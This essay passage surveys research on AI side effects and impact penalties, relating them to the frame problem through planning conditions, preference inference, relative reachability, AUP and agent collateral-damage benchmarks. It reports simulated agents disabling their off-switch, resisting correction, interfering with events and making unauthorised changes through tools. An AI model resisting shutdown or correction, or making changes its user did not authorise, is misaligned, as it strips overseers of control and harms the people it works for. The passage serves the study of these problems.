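Ann can protect the vase by changing the goal to has(Ann, Coffee, s) ∧ ¬broken(Vase, s). The robot then goes through the garden and leaves the door open, and the cat gets out. She can also require the door to be closed, but the robot may then wake the baby.

If the robot's world has 50 fluents, Ann has 49 to consider besides the coffee. Her answers also depend on the errand, since the robot may empty the wastepaper basket when cleaning but should not when fetching coffee. For 20 errands with one intended change each, she has up to 980 decisions to make, about the same as the number of frame axioms the robot needed.

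Ann could instead require that nothing else change, but then no plan would succeed, because making coffee uses up beans and water. Like the law of inertia, her rule needs exceptions. A program can work out the exceptions to inertia from the effect axioms, but those axioms don't specify which changes Ann accepts. The robot also cannot correct this kind of mistake just by looking. If it predicted that a vase would survive and then saw it broken, it would have evidence that the prediction was wrong, but not that Ann cared about the vase.

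*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the difficulty in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to obtain as much of a numerical reward as it can. An agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the agent might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A footnote begins, "Intuitively, this seems related to the frame problem", but does not develop the comparison.

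The relation seems real but limited. In both cases someone has a long list of things that should stay as they are, and would like to replace it with a default. Reiter's axioms shorten the list for a user who already knows what each action changes, but they don't help Ann, who has to say which changes she would mind.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned that an optimiser will often push variables that its objective leaves out to extreme values. Suppose the robot scores more the sooner Ann has her coffee, and every 10 centimetres of clearance it leaves around the vase delays the coffee by a tenth of a second. The best clearance is then zero, however little time this saves. The optimiser has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect the score, such as the colour of the ceiling. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) repeats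 Russell's more drastic example, in which a robot told to fetch coffee might treat killing everyone in line at the coffee shop as acceptable.

### Standing orders for a planner

Researchers in planning had taken up the problem long before. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, borrowed their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. One of their examples was a software agent that receives an order to reduce disk use below 90 per cent and deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They proposed two kinds of condition that a user states once, for all tasks:

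- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, it must remain true after every action in the plan.
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb condition takes priority over the user's orders, so the agent must refuse a request that it cannot carry out without violating the condition. A restore condition has lower priority than the user's orders. In Ann's house, dont-disturb(¬broken(Vase)) keeps the robot out of the hall, and restore(¬open(Door)) makes it close the garden door after bringing the coffee.

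Neither condition requires the agent to fix what was already wrong. If the vase was broken before Ann gave her order, the robot need not mend it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb condition, so these conditions can never contradict one another.

For the disk, the condition is that every item either still exists as a file or is on tape. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each effect with each condition. If deleting paper.tex might violate one, it has four possible responses:

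- **Disavow.** It accepts the action if the effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the file exists.
- **Confront.** If the action does harm only in certain circumstances, the planner makes sure that they do not arise. Deletion removes a file in all circumstances, so this does not help.
- **Evade.** It makes the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse.** It leaves out the action and looks for another way to free up space.

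Weld and Etzioni calculated that each comparison takes time proportional to the number of effects the action has times the length of the condition. They could not say in general how much the conditions would slow the search for a plan. Their method for restore conditions first finds a safe plan and then adds steps to clean up, so it can fail if the plan makes a mess that cannot be undone, even if another plan would have avoided that mess. They did not encounter this failure in the cases they investigated, which they attributed to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

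Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner had complete information and that its action descriptions listed every change. They treated the problem of predicting an action's effects as solved, and worked only on which effects to permit. Their conditions save Ann from repeating herself for each errand, but she still has to think of the vase. Later work has made planners better at satisfying such conditions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022), for example, presents ways to recognise early that a plan cannot avoid a forbidden condition, though the user still has to supply that condition.

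### Asking about the few changes that matter

A robot could ask Ann about all 49 fluents, but she would soon lose patience. Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out which questions are worth asking in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018). Their agent divides the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

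In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving one of two boxes. The room has a third box and another door that no good route would disturb. To find out which features matter, the program computes the best plan as if every unknown feature were free to change, and notes what that plan changes. It then forbids some of those changes, computes the best remaining plan, and continues until no new features turn up. In this case it finds the carpet, two boxes and one door, and raises only those with the user.

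If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest regret in the worst case. Suppose the route over the carpet takes 5 steps, a route through a door takes 8, and a route that the robot knows to be safe takes 12. It may ask about either the carpet or the door:

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed. It takes 12 steps instead of 8, a regret of 4.
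- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet would have been allowed. It takes 12 steps instead of 5, a regret of 7.

So it asks about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. Their program always found a question as good as the one exhaustive search found, and it needed much less computation as the number of features per question grew. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when many features were relevant, while almost any method did well when few were.

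The trials guaranteed that the robot had at least one safe route before it asked anything. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* drops that assumption and looks for the fewest questions, on average, that will either reveal a safe plan or prove that none exists. Both methods need a model that contains the features in question, so a robot cannot ask about a carpet that its model leaves out.

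### What an unbroken vase reveals

People have usually lived in a house for some time before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still standing where they walk every day, they have probably taken care not to break it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used this kind of evidence to try to infer automatically what a reward leaves out. They compared this to the frame problem more explicitly than the 2016 footnote did. A reward is likely to specify the task, but its designer may forget the "frame properties", meaning what the agent should not do.

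Their program assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the world for a certain number of steps before the robot saw it, and that she usually chose actions that served her preferences. For each candidate set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history, s₀ | θ)

It selects the θ that makes s₀ most probable. Suppose Alice would have left the vase whole with probability 0.9 if she cared about it, and 0.1 if she did not. A whole vase is then nine times as likely if she cared. The robot combines the preferences it inferred with the reward it was given, using a weight to balance them.

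Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The robot walked round a vase that the stated reward did not mention. It also avoided stepping on a toy train, but let it keep moving. In another world, the train needed a new battery to keep running. One of Alice's two batteries was gone and the train was still going, so the robot inferred that she wanted it to run and put in the other battery. Numerical penalties on change discourage helpful side effects like this.

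The robot also picked apples, even though its stated reward was zero everywhere, because it saw a basket of apples near some trees. Shah and colleagues were not sure this was desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one it was given.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence about her preferences, and the robot broke it. The robot left the vase alone when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered histories in which she would have had to walk round the vase.

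More generally, the method misses things that people value but have done nothing to preserve. Shah and colleagues gave the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. They also gave the program a list of features and exact knowledge of what each action does. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models and applied the idea to simulated robots. The robots could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it. This makes the approach less dependent on hand-written knowledge, but reproducing a skill does not test whether a robot will avoid breaking the vase.

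### Leaving other people's goals within reach

Klassen and colleagues looked for plans with few side effects in STRIPS, where every fact is an entry on a list. The simplest approach is to count the entries that change without the goal requiring it. Leaving aside the beans, Ann's hall plan changes one entry because the vase breaks, and the garden plan also changes one if the robot leaves the door open. By this measure, a broken vase is no worse than an open door. The garden plan has a lower count only because the robot can close the door afterwards.

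They therefore considered how a change affects others. In one of their worlds, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to get to a tree or some wood, and a raccoon to a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The truck's direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean as many as three squares, and with a better route it blocks only one goal.

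To find such a route, the program extends the planning problem beyond the truck's arrival at the factory. It saves a copy of the state at that point and lets each animal try for each of its goals in turn, restoring the saved state between attempts. Each goal that an animal cannot reach adds a penalty, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that blocks the fewest goals. A related version counts the animals' existing plans that no longer work. This is stricter because the raccoon's existing plan may fail even if it can still reach the fountain by a new path.

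Klassen and colleagues compared these approaches on 12 problems, two of which were copies of another problem with irrelevant objects added. Ordinary planning blocked at least one goal in five problems, and ten goals in all. Plans that tried to spare goals blocked only one, in the world with the truck. Counting changed facts was less reliable. It usually blocked no more goals than ordinary planning, but in one problem it blocked a goal that ordinary planning did not.

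Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while the more careful methods took between 6 seconds and more than three and a half minutes, including the time to prepare the problem. The calculation also assumes that the others act only after the robot has finished.

Ann's list of forbidden changes has become a list of goals that people might want to pursue, which may be easier to write because one goal can protect many facts. If she wants to be able to put flowers in the vase, the robot must neither break it nor lock it in a cupboard. But Klassen and colleagues warned that a robot might protect the listed goals at the expense of unlisted ones. The model must also contain the relevant facts. Hand-written planning models for one task often have no symbol for the vase, so the planner cannot represent the damage. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that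 incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planners of this kind.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) suggest a more general definition. A side effect is negative if it reduces how much the agent could still achieve, as measured by the true reward function, which the agent does not know. This definition explains why the vase matters without mentioning vases, but applying it requires an assumption about what the true reward might be.

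### Agents that use email and calendars

Researchers have begun to count the unrequested changes that language models make when they act through software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks that involved email, calendars and support tickets. It counted an action as collateral damage if it had a side effect that the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person.

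Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs on tasks designed to contain traps. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the trap was an ambiguity and averaged 8.4 per cent for the other kinds. Among models that completed tasks at comparable rates, some caused damage 4.7 times as often as others. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed this difference. Because of the traps, these figures do not show how often agents cause damage in everyday use.

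The test could measure unauthorised changes only because every task included a program that checked the agent's actions against what the user had allowed. Ordinary requests lack such a program. An agent that followed Zhang and colleagues would treat anything unclear as forbidden and ask the user. This may be hard to teach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) included tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the models it trained learned to ask.

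Agents sometimes make unwanted changes because they have lost track of the state of the world, rather than because they have misjudged what the user allows. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a 2026 study by Li, which found that leading agents repeated an action that changes data in 56 to 74 per cent of cases where the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. Few users want the same invoice sent twice, so an agent that resends one probably does not know whether the first went out.

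Labels on tools can help an agent predict what the tools will do. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive, although these labels are only advisory under the specification. An agent can learn from a label that a tool deletes files, but not whether the user wants these particular files deleted.

Exceeding the user's authorisation and causing side effects are related but different problems. An agent can read a private file without permission and change nothing, or it can break a vase while following a route the user told it to take.

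## Do impact penalties for AI systems repeat the logic of inertia?

Ann could also avoid writing a list by putting a price on change in general. The robot would earn a reward for bringing the coffee and pay for whatever it altered on the way, whether or not Ann had thought of it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

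task reward − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the actual state deviates from a baseline, and the weight β sets the price of a deviation. The subtracted term is an impact penalty. Nobody has to list the changes that the task requires, because the agent weighs each change against the reward. An agent that has to make an omelette breaks eggs, since it earns far more by doing so than it pays. An agent that has to cross a room walks round the vase, since breaking it saves only a little time. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much Ann wanted it.

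### Changed from what?

Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

An impact penalty can compare the current state with the starting state, or with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. These two baselines are the same if nothing changes by itself, but they differ as soon as something does. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state is penalized when the hands of a clock move, so it has a reason to stop the clock.

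Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. The agent has to reach a certain square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. It takes the dish away because an eaten dish would be a permanent departure from the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues penalised a robot for any change from the starting state, it immediately broke a toy train, because a broken train stays where it is.

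The inaction baseline removes the motive for interference, since the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But it creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a second simulation, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. It therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts it back.

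*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, when it happens. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

### How much has changed?

One measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire receive the same penalty, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. If an agent has to break an egg, the penalty gives it no further reason to be careful.

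Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper, takes every possible state into account. In a world without chance, let R(x; y) = γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent cannot get from x to y at all, R(x; y) = 0. The deviation is the average loss of reachability:

d = (1 / number of states) · Σ max(R(baseline; y) − R(actual; y), 0)

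where the sum runs over all states y.

For Ann's robot, let a state record only whether the vase is whole and whether the garden door is open. That gives four states. Opening or shutting the door takes one step, breaking the vase takes one step, and nobody can mend it. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | To whole, shut | To whole, open | To broken, shut | To broken, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
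| Baseline (whole, shut) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After the hall plan (broken, shut) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After the garden plan (whole, open) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The hall plan loses 1 in the first column and 0.9 in the second, and gains in the other columns do not count. Its deviation is 1.9 / 4 = 0.475. The garden plan loses 0.1 in the first column and 0.09 in the third, so its deviation is 0.19 / 4 = 0.0475. The penalty for the broken vase is therefore ten times the penalty for the open door.

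Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points, each action subtracts 1, and the robot receives the penalty once, at the end. With β = 4, the hall plan scores 10 − 1 − 1.9 = 7.1 and the garden plan scores 10 − 2 − 0.19 = 7.81, so the robot chooses the garden plan and the vase survives. With β = 1, the hall plan scores higher, at 8.525 against 7.9525. The robot shuts the door afterwards only if β is above about 21.

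Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that the agent could expect for goal i if it did a in situation s and pursued goal i as well as possible from then on. The penalty for an action is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

and the agent's reward becomes

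R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing), and λ is the weight. Random goals can be useful because many goals depend on the same things. A robot that breaks a factory's machines can no longer make any of the products that those machines make. If it protects its ability to pursue a variety of goals, it will probably protect its ability to pursue the right one as well.

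The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. For example, an agent that somebody is about to switch off can achieve more if it disables the off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that, but AUP counts the gain as a large change.

### Belts, boxes and off-switches

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one with the best score, though the agent never received that score. The results therefore show how well each penalty can work when someone who already knows the desired behaviour sets the weight.

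In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0 when measured from the starting state, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than none. Both did almost perfectly with the other two baselines. With the vase on the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0 because the agent put the vase back. When γ was 1, the agent did not put it back, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

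In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shorter route left the box stuck in a corner. The measure based on returning to the baseline scored 0 with every baseline, because even the push on the longer route cannot be exactly undone. The other two measures scored almost perfectly.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds. All the agents below except the one without a penalty could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. AUP used 30 random goals.

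| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves vase rescued | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
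| AUP, stepwise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The advantage in the table therefore comes from these two choices, and the random goals may contribute little. In the world with the box, five random goals were enough.

A version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, even though the agent would be switched off if it kept doing nothing, and being off is worth 0. To get a larger penalty, the agent has to predict what happens if it does nothing for several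 steps.

### A larger world

These worlds have a few dozen states at most. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and called for further research before anyone applied relative reachability or AUP to such environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. It earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places, but not for leaving the fragile green cells alone.

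Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network trained on 100,000 observations from random wandering compressed pictures of the world into one number, which served as the goal. Side effects were measured as the difference between the green cells at the end and those that would have existed without the agent, though nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

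| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells, more green cells about | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | higher (111%) |

An agent given a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. In the last task, where cells appear whatever the agent does, the starting-state problem recurred on a larger scale, and the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

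The results are encouraging, but nobody has a good explanation for them. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight. They tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in, usually a set of eight. In the easy task, though, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode took place in a new world. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

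### Is doing nothing a good standard?

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, first object that inaction is not always safe. If a robot driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that on a winding road the stepwise baseline is always a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

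The stepwise baseline also discourages some useful tidying up. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. An agent that looks ahead is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Shutting the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty, because by then the vase would break by default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, where the door stays shut and the vase stays whole.

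That brings back the motive to return the rescued vase to the belt. One could remove this motive by continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no definite point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. They trace the difficulty to both baselines' failure to distinguish a means to the task, such as the open door, from its purpose, such as the unbroken vase. For tasks with a definite goal, they suggest using a causal graph, which somebody would have to supply, to find what follows from reaching the goal, and letting the agent undo anything else.

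Another objection is that a measure of deviation can ignore how harmful each change is. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting λ does not help, because any weight low enough to keep the plant running still allows the poison. The designer has to list which kinds of waste are harmful, and the penalty was meant to make such lists unnecessary.

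Impact penalties also work poorly in chaotic environments. If taking a step eventually changes the weather, then every action has an enormous impact, and an agent that predicts the weather well has more reason to stand still than one that predicts it badly. Lindner and colleagues mention a proposal to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that disturbances from elsewhere average out, but they knew of nobody who had built this into a penalty. They also warn that the range of useful weights may be very small, so a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

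### Keeping options open for a goal learned late

In 2022 Turner and colleagues offered a reason for having such a penalty at all. They consider an agent that begins with only a guess about its goal and learns the true goal later. If it has the same probability p of learning the goal at each step, its best plan until then is the one that maximises

(1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average value attainable from s)

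where the averages are over the goals it might turn out to have. An equivalent formula looks much like an impact penalty:

average reward − p / (1 − p) · (average value attainable after inaction − average value attainable from s)

A designer can therefore choose the weight by estimating how soon they will correct the agent. If they expect to do so after about five steps, they should set p to 1/5, which makes the weight 1/4.

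In one test of attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact penalty, the agent learned its goal at the tenth step. In a world with a box, AUP did better than an agent without a penalty for 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world with a person to avoid, it did better for only 493, and the researchers were unsure why. But AUP did far better in both worlds when the true goal was what people would want, which was to finish the task without the side effect.

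The formula gives a reason to keep options open, but not to choose any particular baseline. Its inaction term describes what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. That term is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect which plan is best. An agent that followed the formula would still have a reason to take the customer's sushi, because more goals are attainable while the dish exists. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty from their theory, and that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

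*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the options preserved by AUP and the future-task method of 2020 are the agent's own. An agent can keep its own options open in ways that harm other people, and Turner and colleagues warn that it might prevent people from correcting it. Klassen and colleagues' truck avoids this fault by leaving the beaver and the raccoon able to reach their goals, but it needs a list of those goals.

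Recent work has kept the same design. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual baseline as one in which the agent takes no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes, the combination with which AUP failed the off-switch test. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model with rewards but keep it close to its pretrained version, though the baseline there is the pretrained model's behaviour rather than a state of the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that such limits reduce risk but also the value a system can produce.

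### Likeness without descent

Amodei and colleagues suggested in a 2016 footnote that the side effects problem is connected to the frame problem. Krakovna and colleagues called it "related to the frame problem" in 2018, citing McCarthy and Hayes, and explained in 2020 that both problems involve a long list of things that stay, or should stay, the same. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also write that designers "face a frame problem".

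None of these papers derives a penalty from axioms about inertia. Krakovna and colleagues present theirs as an improvement on methods for safe exploration, which keep a learning robot from going anywhere it cannot return from. They thank Murray Shanahan for comments on drafts, so at least one veteran of the frame problem read the work, but that hardly shows that the formulas came from logic. The resemblance the papers document is limited to the long list. The parallels below go further than the papers do and are only analogies.

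Both methods replace the list with a default and exceptions, but they handle exceptions differently. In the situation calculus, an effect axiom for moving a block overrides inertia for that block's position, regardless of anything else about the case. An impact penalty has no such axioms, so the agent makes an exception whenever the reward exceeds the penalty. This is why Ann's robot spares the vase at β = 4 and breaks it at β = 1.

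Inertia and impact penalties also both favour the status quo, but for different reasons. Assuming inertia makes sense if the world is fairly stable, while penalising change makes sense if the world is already much as people want it, which Shah and colleagues think is likely where people have been living and working. A blocked drain meets only the first condition, because it will stay blocked although people want it cleared.

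Assuming that things stay as they are is not enough when some things move by themselves. A logician then has to add the law by which a ball falls, and the designer of an impact penalty has to measure change against a forecast of the world without the agent instead of against the starting state. Such a penalty depends on a solution to the prediction problem, because the agent cannot compare two futures unless it can work out what each would contain. The planning agents in the gridworlds had perfect models for this purpose.

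Inertia and impact penalties both depend on the choice of variables. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warned that penalties on the distance between states are probably sensitive to this choice. A penalty that counts changed facts would be enormous for switching on Fodor's refrigerator, because every particle becomes a fridgeon. Relative reachability avoids this problem because facts about fridgeons add no new possible states. But it still depends on how finely the designer divides the states. With γ = 1, breaking Ann's vase puts two of the four states out of reach, a deviation of 0.5. If the designer distinguishes nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can turn any of them into any other, there are 20 states and the robot still loses only two, so the deviation falls to 0.1.

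Delayed effects are a problem for both as well. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the stepwise baseline at the moment of impact already contains a broken vase, so the agent incurs no penalty unless it looked ahead when it let go. The offsetting agent also resembles the unwanted model in the Yale shooting problem, where the gun's unloading avoids an exception to inertia for Fred's death, much as breaking the rescued vase removes the deviation that the rescue created. In both cases, a method that minimises change accepts an extra event because it keeps another from being counted, and the proposed repairs require causal knowledge, as did those for the ramification problem. But the logic gave a wrong prediction, whereas the agent correctly predicts that the vase will break.

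### When the default becomes a motive

Inertia is a prediction that things will stay as they are, while an impact penalty is an evaluation of changes to them. A program that wrongly predicts that sushi will stay on a conveyor belt has no reason, from that error alone, to interfere with it. But an agent that is penalized when the sushi disappears has a reason to take it off the belt before a customer can eat it.

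As with Ann's vase, looking corrects only the prediction. The agent holding the dish sees what it expected, so a person has to notice the problem and change the penalty. Turner and colleagues assumed in 2019 that designers would repeatedly correct the reward after seeing what the agent did. Their method needs the agent to accept such corrections, including being switched off. In their tests, only two versions of AUP left the off-switch alone. Both looked several steps ahead, compared acting with inaction, and counted gains as well as losses.
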